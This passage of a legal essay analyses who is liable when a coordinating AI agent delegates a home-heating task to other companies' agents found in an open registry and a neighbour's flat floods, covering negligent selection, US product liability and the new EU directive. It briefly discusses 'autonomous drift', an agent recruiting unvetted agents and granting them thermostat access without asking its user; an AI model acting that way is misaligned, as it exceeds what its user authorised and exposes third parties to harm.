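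Banks also had established customs. The bank in Salt Lake City knew that fifteen Idaho banks had already failed that year, and it had no right to examine the one in Buhl. The Utah court still held that the Salt Lake City bank was not negligent, because it had collected the cheque the way banks in the area ordinarily did. Open search is too new to have such customs, so A could not defend itself by showing that its agent did what coordinating agents usually do.

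### Brokers: whoever chooses must choose carefully

Ben needs a rule that protects people outside the chain, and negligent selection is one. The Minnesota Supreme Court set out the usual version in *Alonzo v. Menholt* (2024), taking it from section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American tort law. If work will put others at risk of physical harm unless it is done skilfully and carefully, the person hiring a contractor for it must take reasonable care to choose a competent and careful one. Anyone hurt because the hirer chose carelessly can sue the hirer.

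The hirer is liable for its own bad choice of contractor, not vicariously for what the contractor did, so the ordinary rule that hirers do not answer for contractors is no defence. A majority of states recognise the claim.

In *Alonzo*, a farm hired a neighbouring farm to haul sugar beets. The neighbour's driver, who had a suspended licence and several convictions for driving while impaired, crossed the centre line and hit another truck. The first farm had never asked how its neighbour screened drivers. The Minnesota Supreme Court recognised a claim for negligently selecting a contractor for the first time, but its judges divided evenly on whether these facts justified a trial, and the first farm won.

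The court explained that a hirer must take more care in choosing a contractor when the work is more dangerous or requires more skill. For simple work with little risk, a hirer can assume that a contractor with a good reputation is competent. For highly dangerous work that requires special skill, the hirer may have to go to "considerable pains" to investigate. The victim must also show that the quality that made the contractor a bad choice caused the harm.

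Freight brokers are a closer match for A, because their whole business is matching customers with carriers. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the broker C.H. Robinson had arranged for Caribe Transport to carry a load. Caribe's driver veered off course in Illinois and hit Shawn Montgomery's stopped truck, and Montgomery lost a leg. Caribe had only a "conditional" safety rating. Montgomery alleged that federal regulators had found fault with its drivers' qualifications and working hours, its maintenance and its crash rate, and that C.H. Robinson knew or should have known this.

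The lower courts threw out the claim against the broker because a 1994 statute stops states from regulating brokers' prices, routes and services. On May 14, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. The Court held that a duty to choose a safe trucking company falls within the statute's exception for state safety rules "with respect to motor vehicles". It did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless.

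Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, wrote separately that the case was closer than the Court's opinion might suggest. He accepted that brokers often have difficulty comparing the safety of trucking companies, and that consumers will pay part of the cost of lawsuits and extra checks. But he expected brokers to have a good defence if they act reasonably and use reputable companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026), advises brokers to adopt a selection policy, document their vetting and ask hard questions.

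Brokers can meet this duty because regulators have done much of the work. A broker must pick a federally registered carrier, and can look up safety ratings that the carrier did not write. Trucking companies must carry a minimum of insurance, so that they can pay for accidents. (Brokers need not, which Kavanaugh took as some evidence that Congress had not expected victims to sue them.)

Open agent registries have no real equivalent of this, since companies write their own agent cards and relevance scores do not measure safety. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that independent bodies certify agents, and that high-risk providers may have to take out insurance or post a bond first.

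### Was C a careless choice?

If A's agent is A's instrument, its choice of C counts as A's choice. Ben would then have to show that controlling the heating is work that risks physical harm, as section 411 requires. In an empty flat in winter it probably is, since the Restatement counts damage to property as physical harm. Ana could not use section 411 to claim for her missing money, because that loss is purely financial.

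It is harder to say whether A chose carelessly. C.H. Robinson allegedly ignored a poor safety rating, but C had no rating. A could argue that it read everything available and found nothing wrong. Ben could reply that a hirer may rely on a contractor's good reputation only if the contractor has one, and that A should not have given an unknown agent control of a thermostat in January without testing it. I think Ben has the better argument, at least for an agent that can change the temperature of someone's home. It would be weaker for B's agent, which only supplied a forecast.

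Ben has one advantage over most victims of badly chosen contractors. Under section 411, a hirer who picks a contractor without the right skill or equipment is not liable for that contractor's momentary inattention. A human engineer who forgets about frost once may have been inattentive. But C's agent had no low-temperature check, which is more like missing equipment, and a test could have revealed this before the job began.

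The duty may not reach far down a chain. The trial judge in *Alonzo* thought a hirer's responsibility did not extend to the people its contractor hired. One appeal judge disagreed, and thought a jury could find that the first farm should have known its neighbour was careless in hiring drivers. If C's agent had passed the thermostat to a fourth company's agent, Ben would need a court to agree with the appeal judge.

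### What a careful coordinating agent would check

No court has said what checks an AI agent must make before it delegates, but the older cases suggest some.

| What A's agent could do | Closest precedent | Effect in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the signature on C's card and identify the company behind it | Registered carriers | Would not stop the flood, but Ben would know whom to sue |
| Ask for proof of insurance | Trucking companies' compulsory cover | Would not stop the flood, but C could more likely pay |
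| Ask whether C's agent has a low-temperature cut-off | The broker's hard questions | Would probably prevent the flood, if C's agent answered accurately |
| Give C's agent an invented cold week and see what it does | Greater care for riskier work | Would very probably prevent the flood |
| Pass on every limit Ana set and ask C's agent to repeat them | The bank's duty to give proper instructions | Would very probably prevent the flood |

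Businesses told the Minnesota court that a duty to vet contractors would bring cost and delay. That objection is weaker when software does the vetting, because A's agent could run the cold-week test in far less time than a farmer needs to check a driver's record. Testing every agent for every small task would still be wasteful, and section 411 does not require it. A could reserve the test for agents that will control something dangerous or expensive.

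Closer checking also brings A nearer to the control that triggers vicarious liability. *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026), in the trade magazine Commercial Carrier Journal, describes brokers as having to oversee carriers properly without appearing to control them. Asking a question or passing on a frost limit should be safe for A, because customers routinely do both with independent contractors.

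If C's agent had passed the cold-week test and then failed in Ana's flat, Ben could hardly say that A had chosen it carelessly, though he could still complain that A's agent never mentioned the frost limit.

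## Is the team a product under American law, and who made it?

If A had tested C's agent and the flat had flooded anyway, Ben would struggle to prove that A was careless. Product liability might still help him, because it is a form of strict liability and does not depend on a contract. Ben would have to show that at least one of the agents was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the flood. To sue over the team as a whole, he would also have to show that somebody made it.

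*The platform is the product*, by Morgan Mitruka on SCOCAblog, traces this form of strict liability to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle, Traynor argued that manufacturers can anticipate hazards and insure against them, while the public cannot. Buyers could no longer judge whether factory goods were sound, and few of them bought directly from the maker. Ben is even further from the makers, since he did not buy anything.

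### Three kinds of defect

- **Manufacturing defect.** One item departs from the maker's own design, like a bottle with a crack in it.
- **Design defect.** The design is unreasonably dangerous, so every item has the same fault.
- **Failure to warn.** The product comes without a warning or instruction that would have made it reasonably safe.

Ben would mainly allege design defects. C designed an agent with no low-temperature check, and A designed one that could drop a user's limits. A's lapse is closer to a design defect than to a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the software has the same tendency to drop limits. It does look a little like a manufacturing defect, since A's agent may pass on frost limits most of the time and A never intended it to drop them.

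California has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and most people expect a heating controller not to let the pipes freeze. Under the risk-benefit test, the court weighs the design's benefits against its risks, considering whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. A frost check is cheap, so C would have trouble defending a design without one.

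California also puts the burden of the risk-benefit test on the defendant. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help Ben, who cannot see inside any of the agents. In many other states, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, which makes a design claim much more like a negligence claim.

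### Is software a product at all?

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of the American rules, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Services do not count. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Bills in Congress would classify AI systems as products, and the EU's new directive expressly covers software and components, but American judges are still deciding the question case by case.

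The best-known decision on an AI system is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The defendants argued that the app was a service. On May 21, 2025, the court let the product claims proceed only to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore bring product claims over the app's failure to check users' ages and its characters' imitation of human mannerisms, but not over what the characters said.

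The court drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the app was defective and had distracted the driver. The case is encouraging for Ben because that plaintiff, too, was harmed by someone using the software. The *Garcia* court also noted that Florida extends strict liability to foreseeable bystanders, and a neighbour is an easily foreseeable victim of a burst pipe.

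*Garcia* is only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. The court assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

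Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says *Garcia* confirms that courts now look at what an AI system does and how its maker designed it. Some courts do, but California's are divided even about ordinary apps. The judge in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held that social media platforms are not products, though the plaintiff still won in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. In *Neville v. Snap*, a judge in the same county called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims against Snapchat continue. Two California courts have treated the Uber app as part of a transport service, while a federal court applying California law held that it was a product.

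The chatbot cases that might settle the question are mostly at an early stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI, and the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused disputes over whether the complaints were adequate. In April a federal judge allowed another strict-liability suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, to continue, but decided only that it need not wait for a related state case, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains. The state case may matter more to Ben because the victim, Suzanne Adams, was not the user. Her son killed her after using ChatGPT.

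Google and OpenAI are contesting product status. Google argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

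### When the maker of a part must pay

Section 5 of the same Restatement covers companies that supply parts. As the Florida court summarised it in *Garcia*, a supplier is liable for harm from the finished product if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. If the part was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. For example, the maker of a sound electric motor is not liable for harm from a badly designed toy that contains it, but may be liable if its engineers helped design the toy.

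Garcia accused Google of being a component maker. She alleged that the model behind Character.AI began at Google, that Google contributed technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. The court held that the claim would have failed if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public, but the alleged contributions went further, so the claim could proceed. The court contrasted them with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied making the app "or any component part of it". The settlement left the point undecided.

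Srinivasan objects that this doctrine assumes parts chosen in advance. The objection is strong where the claim depends on substantial participation. C's engineers made their agent accept messages in a standard format, much as a lamp maker fits a standard plug, but they did nothing to fit it into a team with A's and B's agents.

The objection is much weaker when the part is defective. A company that makes brake fluid does not know which cars will contain it, but it is still liable if the fluid fails. If the missing frost check makes C's agent a defective product, C is liable no matter who or what selected the agent. Runtime assembly is a problem mainly when every part is sound but the combination is dangerous. Normally the company that designed the whole would be liable, but in Ana's case it is not obvious that anyone designed it.

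### Did anyone make the team?

A is the most plausible maker. Its software split the task, found the other agents and wrote their instructions, and Ana received the result under A's name. A carmaker is still the manufacturer when robots do the welding, but its engineers choose the parts beforehand. A closer comparison may be a paint-shop machine that mixes colours on request. Its maker doesn't choose each mixture but does decide how the machine combines paints, and would have difficulty denying responsibility if the machine readily combined two that gave off a toxic gas. Even this comparison is slightly too favourable to Ben's case, because the shop chooses which paints to stock, as an administrator chooses which agents to put on an approved list, whereas in an open search the software finds the agents itself.

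Ben may not need to prove that A made anything. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that another company had sold through its site. SCOCAblog explains that strict liability in California applies to every company in the chain of distribution if the policies behind the doctrine support it. Amazon controlled both the product and the transaction. A chose C's agent, gave it access to the thermostat and was the only company Ana dealt with. If a court regards A as a distributor of C's agent, A could be liable for the missing frost check even though C was an independent contractor and A chose it with care. A would reply that it used C's agent to do a job and never sold it to anyone. The registry is further removed than A because it ranked the candidates and played no part in the handoff.

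Ana does not seem to be the assembler. The team formed at her request, but she did not choose any of its parts. And strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, whereas Ana is a householder who wanted a lower bill.

Another possibility is that the team was never a product, in which case nobody made it. A boiler, a thermostat and a weather radio do not become one product when someone uses them together. The team had no name or price, and there may never be another like it. Mitruka argues for treating apps as products because companies make them in bulk and give every user the same design. That reasoning fits the three agents well but not the team, so a court would have good reason to find that each agent is a product and the team is not.

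### A fault in the choosing or a fault in the team

That finding weakens Ben's case less than he might expect, because he can often describe a bad combination of agents as a defect in A's agent. Under the Restatement, courts judge a product as it was at the time of sale or distribution. A's agent already had its method of choosing and instructing other agents when A released it, even though the team did not yet exist.

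Experts can also test a method. They could give A's agent a thousand heating requests and count how often it drops a limit or hires a controller without a cut-off. They could compare it with a safer design, such as one that copies every limit word for word into each handoff, or one that gives an agent access to a thermostat only after confirming that the agent has frost protection. A could have built either design without having heard of C. To test the team instead, experts would have to reconstruct three agents as they were that week, and the developers may have changed them since. The court would then have to decide what an ordinary consumer expects of a combination that nobody had seen before.

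*Acting with AI* offers some support for a claim of this kind. It would apply strict product liability, among other rules, to "autonomous drift", in which an agent changes its own subgoals or starts using unvetted tools without checking with the user. A's agent fits that description because it recruited strangers without asking Ana. But it also fits the paper's description of a collaborator, an agent that works out how to reach a goal the user has set, because Ana set a goal and left the method open. The paper would apply different rules to collaborators.

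A claim about A's method would not cover every accident. Suppose A's agent had relayed every limit, C's agent had passed a realistic test, and the two had then interacted in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Ben could not point to a defect in either agent, so he would need a court to treat the team itself as the defective product. Srinivasan's objection is strongest here and weaker in Ana's case, where A's and C's agents each had a fault of its own.

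### Warning about parts that others supply

A company may also have to warn about someone else's part. *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned two Navy sailors who developed cancer after exposure to asbestos on ships. The defendants had made pumps, turbines and other equipment that needed asbestos parts or insulation, but had delivered it without them, and the Navy added the asbestos later. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn when

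- its product requires the part;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use; and
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A's agent could not control the heating by itself, so for this task it arguably required an agent like C's. Ana had no reason to suspect that her frost limit might be lost between agents. It is harder to say that the combination was *likely* to be dangerous, since most such teams would presumably lower a bill without causing a flood. A could also meet the duty easily, since a line in the terms of service might be enough, whether or not Ana read it.

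*DeVries* is a maritime law decision, and states can take a different view, as California's Supreme Court did in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), which also involved asbestos on a Navy ship. It held that a manufacturer is generally not liable for harm from another company's product, with exceptions if its own product contributed substantially to the harm or if it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the products. Ben could rely on both exceptions, because A's agent left out the frost limit and brought the other two agents together.

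### Ben's claims against C and B

C is Ben's best target in product liability. He complains that its agent turned off the heating, which is an action, not an idea or expression. The law firm Baker McKenzie says more generally that agents take AI from producing content to taking actions, and it expects the rules on defects, component parts and warnings to matter in Californian suits over agents.

C would argue that it provides a heating service rather than a product, because it runs the agent on its own computers and has never delivered a copy to anyone. Ben could answer that services usually involve individual attention and a direct relationship with the customer, whereas C runs the same software for every customer and no person at C used judgement about Ana's flat. C would also blame A for leaving out the limit. But harm can have more than one cause, and a heating controller is not very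 safe if it relies on someone remembering to mention frost. This point about safety would be less persuasive if C sold a general-purpose switch, because the maker of such a switch cannot know what it will control.

The claim against B is weak because its agent supplied a forecast, and courts generally do not treat information as a product. In *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), a California appeal court left room for a claim that a program itself was defective, rather than the information it produced. Ben could argue that B's program was defective because it did not attach assumptions to its forecasts. B would reply that assumptions are also information, and would probably win.

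Another company may have trained the model inside C's agent. If that company offers the same model to everyone and did not help C build the agent, it resembles the seat maker more than it resembles Google in Garcia's allegations. Ben would then have to prove that the model itself was defective, which would be difficult when C could have prevented the flood with an ordinary temperature check.

### Ana's missing money

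In the payment variant, a product liability claim probably fails however bad the software was. Product liability covers injury to people and damage to property other than the defective product itself, and Ana lost 100,000 without any damage to her property. Ben could claim for his ruined floor and for the rent he lost while the flat was uninhabitable, because the lost rent follows from physical damage.

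This is the economic-loss rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, and refused product claims for the repairs and lost income. It reasoned that buyers and sellers can divide such risks by contract. That reasoning fits Ana and A, who have a contract, better than Ana and C, because she could not have bargained with a company she had never heard of. Courts generally treat money lost in this way as purely financial loss, though Ana could argue that money is property too.

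Negligence law has a similar rule, with exceptions that may suit her better. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor hired by a county took too long to renovate the heating and air conditioning of an airport restaurant. The restaurant had no contract with him, but the California Supreme Court let it sue for lost business. The same court explained in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the exception protects someone a particular transaction was meant to benefit. A hired C to make a payment for Ana, so she can reasonably argue that the transaction was meant to benefit her, though C would reply that it knew only of A.

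American courts also allow some claims over carelessly supplied information, which could cover B's unstated assumption. But the supplier must usually have intended the information for the claimant or a limited group that includes her, or known that the recipient would pass it on to her or that group. Unless A's agent mentioned Ana, B can argue that it did not know she existed.

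## Does the EU's new product liability law reach the team?

If Ana and Ben lived in Hamburg, Ben would not have to argue about whether software is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 8, 2026, a date that the EU corrected by one day in May. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

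An agent released in 2025 may still fall under the new rules. Under recital 40 of the European Union's *liability for defective products* (2024), a product is made available again when a software update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially changes it. The recitals explain the directive's articles and help courts interpret them. For simplicity, suppose that A, B and C all released their agents after the start date.

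### Each agent is probably a product

Under recital 13, software is a product whether it sits on the customer's device or runs in the cloud, so C's agent is a product even though C never delivered a copy of it to anyone. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has it made, or puts its own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this definition to AI agents and concludes that a company is an agent's manufacturer if it develops the agent or sells it under its own brand.

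C could still argue that it sells a heating service, because the directive does not cover services as such. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes that a provider supplies a product if it makes software available as a tool for others, and a service if it itself uses the software to deliver something else. C's agent accepts a task, decides on a temperature and reports back, which could count as either.

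Even a service provider may be liable for the software it uses. In *Veedfald* (2001), a hospital made a defective liquid, and another hospital run by the same municipality used it to treat a patient. The EU Court of Justice applied product liability although the patient had received a medical service. The European Law Institute reasons that a company that develops software for its own service could likewise be liable as the software's manufacturer. It warns that the Court might not extend the ruling to software closely interwoven with the service. C's software is closely interwoven with its service, which consists of little besides the software.

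B has a better argument, much as it does in California, because recital 13 excludes information and its forecast is information.

### When other agents make a product unsafe

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, so it does not matter how much Ana knew about AI agents. Under Article 7(2)(d), a court must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effect on a product of other products that can be expected to be used with it, including through a connection, as in a smart home (Recital 32).

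C published an agent card that invited tasks from anyone, so it could easily foresee that some coordinating agent would send an incomplete instruction, even if it could not have foreseen A's agent in particular. A court would probably ask only whether C could foresee the kind of product its agent would work with, because a smart lamp's maker doesn't know which brand of hub a customer will buy either. On that test, C's agent is defective if it is safe only when the agents giving it instructions are careful.

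The same reasoning applies to A. Some heating agents in an open registry will have no frost check, so a coordinating agent that drops frost limits is foreseeably dangerous. A warning in the terms of service would not change this, because under recital 31 a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing what might go wrong.

A also cannot defend itself by saying that the team did not exist when A released its agent. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes that defence when the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still update a product still controls it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this strict liability covers defects that come from a system's learning after deployment.

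### Did A control the connection to C?

So far, A answers only for its own agent. The directive may also make it answer for C's agent, if that agent is a component of A's product. A component is any item integrated into a product or inter-connected with it. It can be a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Recital 17's examples are live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. These closely resemble B's forecast and C's heating control.

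Under Article 8(1), A is liable for damage from a defective component if the connection was within A's control. Under Article 4(5), it was if A "performs" the connection or "authorises or consents to" someone else making it. It is unclear whether a company that builds an agent to search an open registry does any of these things each time the agent finds an unfamiliar agent.

A would rely on recital 18. Under it, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands, or failing to prohibit it. A computer maker, for instance, does not consent to every device that fits its ports. A would argue that it gave its agent the ability to connect and never ruled C out, and that neither amounts to consent. It had never heard of C and could not inspect C's agent. If open search amounted to consent, A would be liable for defects in any agent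 its software might pick, including agents built after A released its own.

The directive allows for some connections that are outside the manufacturer's control. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, notes that people can download software and later integrate it into products without the manufacturer's control. Recital 18 protects companies like the maker of Ana's thermostat, which made a device that other software could operate and took no part in what followed.

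But A did more than make a connection possible. In Ana's case, A's own software searched for C's agent, selected it and gave it access to the thermostat, whereas a customer who plugs a device into a computer makes the connection personally. If a program is an instrument of the company that runs it, A performed the connection, and whether A consented no longer matters. Recital 18 limits what counts as consenting to a connection, but not what counts as performing one.

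A might argue that Ana started the process, but she asked for a lower bill and did not know that the agent would connect to anything but her thermostat. A's argument would be stronger if she had installed the agent on her own computer and switched on open search herself.

How A presents its product could also decide whether it is liable. Recital 50 describes a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app, although the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. The television maker is liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's maker. A presents C's work as part of its own product in much the same way if it advertises an agent that manages your heating, but if it advertises a service that finds other companies' agents, it looks more like a company that recommends brands.

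Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, offers a broader reason to hold A responsible. In Wagner's view, the directive rests on the principle that liability follows control over risks. A self-driving car turns its driver into a passenger, so liability should move to the manufacturer that decides how the car behaves. Ana is in a similar position to that passenger. But Wagner is mainly concerned with shifting liability from users to manufacturers, and here two manufacturers shared control. A chose C's agent and instructed it, while C decided how it would behave. A cannot see inside C's agent, but the television maker cannot see inside the video app either, and the directive still makes it liable.

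A probably controlled the connection, mainly because it ran the software that made the connection. No court has decided this question. It is easier to answer for a fixed team, because A's engineers would have made the connections themselves, and for a list of agents that A has approved.

### What this means for A, B and C

| Company | If A controlled the connections | If A did not control them |
|---|---|---|
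| A | Liable for its agent's dropped frost limit and for defects in B's and C's agents | Liable only for the dropped frost limit |
| B | Liable if its forecasting service was defective and made A's product unsafe | Liable only if its program, not just its forecast, was defective |
| C | Liable for the missing frost check | Liable for the missing frost check |

In the flood as it happened, Ben can sue A and C either way, because each company's own agent had a fault. Under recital 36, a component's maker is still liable when someone connects the component outside the main manufacturer's control, provided the component is itself a product. This helps Ben against C but not much against B, because B's forecast is not a product. The forecast might still count as a related service, but only if A controlled the connection.

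A's control matters more if A's agent passes on the frost limit and C's agent ignores it. A then has to pay for C's defect if A controlled the connection. Otherwise Ben can claim only from C, and he could get nothing if C is bankrupt.

The directive also offers a way around the American problem of deciding who made the team. If A controlled the connections, A's agent is the product and B's and C's agents are its components, even if nobody designed the combination. If all three agents worked well alone but interacted dangerously, Ben could argue that A's product, with its components, was less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

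A would reply that nobody could have foreseen the interaction. Foreseeability is one of the circumstances a court weighs. A could also use the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect even with the most advanced knowledge available. Ben would cite recital 32, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It is unclear how a court would reconcile the recital with the defence. A dropped frost limit is a much easier case, since a simple test would reveal it.

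If C is based outside the EU, Ben can also claim from the company that imported C's agent or from C's authorised representative in the EU, but there may be neither. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that most American providers of AI agents have not yet dealt with a product safety rule that requires a responsible person in the EU. If Ben cannot identify anyone in the EU who is liable, he can ask a distributor to name someone. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. A might count as a distributor of C's agent, for the same reasons that it might in California.

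The registry is probably not liable, because Ana never saw it. The one-month rule extends to online platforms on which consumers make contracts with traders, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied the product.

### How Ben can get evidence

Ben still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Under Article 9, once he has shown enough to make his claim plausible, perhaps with the thermostat's record of when the heating went off, a court must order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence they hold. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. Under recital 42, a defendant may have to create a document from its records, such as a readable timeline of the messages between the agents. This is a big change for Germany. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and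 Kristensen, 2026) says that German law does not generally provide for disclosure in civil cases.

Ben should sue all three companies, because Article 9 covers only evidence at a defendant's disposal. A can hand over the messages it exchanged with C but not C's code or internal logs. If C is not a defendant, Ben's access to its code and logs depends on national law.

Article 10 then lets Ben replace some of his proof with presumptions. A court must presume that a product was defective if

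- its manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it should;
- it breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of damage; or
- it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

A heating agent that lets pipes freeze in January may have obviously malfunctioned, but C would say that it followed A's message. Causation is easier for Ben to prove. Once he has established the defect, the court must presume the causal link if the damage is typical of that defect, and burst pipes are typical of a missing frost check.

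Another presumption covers technically complex cases. If Ben still faces excessive difficulty proving his case after disclosure, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning and the inner workings of AI systems as possible causes of such difficulty. Ben does not have to explain how C's system works or why this makes his case hard to prove.

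*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless predicts disputes over what counts as a defect in complex, adaptive systems. This is a serious concern for A's agent, which may leave out a limit one day and relay it the next. It is less serious for C's agent, because that agent either has a frost check or does not.

These rules are weaker when records are poor, because C cannot disclose a log it never kept. Under recital 46, courts should presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but where no law requires it, Ben must rely on the presumption for complex cases. All the presumptions can be rebutted, and each concerns a single product. If Ben can show only that one of the three agents must have been at fault, the directive does not determine which one. The European Law Institute notes that national law still governs such questions of alternative causation.

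### Can C blame A's instructions?

C's most promising defence is in Article 11(1)(f). The maker of a component is not liable if it proves that the defect in the larger product is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. C would argue that A designed an agent that dropped the frost limit, and that A's instruction was to save as much as possible.

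The defence seems meant for a manufacturer that sends a supplier a bad specification before the supplier makes the part. Here, C had finished its agent long before A's message arrived. A message from one program to another during a task may not count as an instruction from one manufacturer to another. Leaving out the frost check was also C's own design decision, made without instructions from A.

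The defence protects only component makers that are liable under Article 8(1)(b), which applies if A controlled the connection. If A did not control it, Ben sues C as the manufacturer of a defective product, and C cannot use the defence. C might therefore want a court to find that A was in control. Even then, Ben could argue that C's agent is both a component and a product in its own right, so that C is liable in both roles and the defence covers only one.

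B could make better use of Article 11(1)(f). A designed the product that used the forecast to decide whether to turn off the heating, and nobody told B about that use.

### Ben can claim the whole loss from one company

If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. Ben can collect all 100,000 euros from whichever of them is easiest to sue.

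Under Article 13, someone else's act or omission does not reduce a company's liability for a defective product, even if it contributed to the damage. C therefore owes Ben the same amount even though A left out the limit. The companies would also owe him the same amount if Ana had forgotten to set a frost limit. Only fault by Ben, or by someone he is responsible for, could reduce his claim, and Ben is a neighbour who did nothing to contribute to the damage.

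Under Article 15, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. So the permission to delegate that could protect A under California's agency law does not protect A here.

A company that pays Ben can then seek recourse from the others under Article 14, and national law decides the details. There is an exception for small software companies. If A had integrated C's software as a component and agreed by contract not to seek recourse from C, A would bear the cost itself. Two companies whose agents met during a task are unlikely to have negotiated such an agreement, although C could try to include one in its terms for accepting work. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that the German and Slovak drafts left the exception out. The German government considered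 it unnecessary because existing contract law already allows such waivers.

### Lost money, business property and free software

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. It covers the damage to Ben's floor and any material losses that result.

The directive does not cover Ana's missing 100,000. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability, and the European Law Institute gives the example of flawed investment software that reduces someone's wealth. Ana cannot claim the payment as a loss of data either, since the bank's records correctly show where her money went. The gap already matters in practice. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the losses themselves. Ana would have to rely on her contract with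 A or on other national law, which the directive leaves intact.

The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes. If the flat below Ana's had been a dentist's surgery, the dentist could not have used the directive to claim for the ruined equipment. Wagner criticises this exclusion and sees no good reason to treat businesses worse. The exclusion is particularly hard to justify for a flood, because water does the same damage to a surgery as to a home, and the dentist would have had no more say than Ben in which agents Ana's request reached.

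Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software supplied in exchange for money, or in most cases for personal data, counts as commercial even if it is open source. Suppose C were a hobbyist who wrote an open-source heating agent and gave it away. Ben would have no claim against the hobbyist under the directive. But under recital 15, a company that integrates free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software. If A controlled the connection, A would be liable for the hobbyist's missing frost check. If A did not control it, and A's own agent had worked properly, nobody would be liable under the directive.

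### Countries that will miss the deadline

A directive binds companies only through the national laws that member states pass to put it into effect, and the deadline for passing them is December 9, 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

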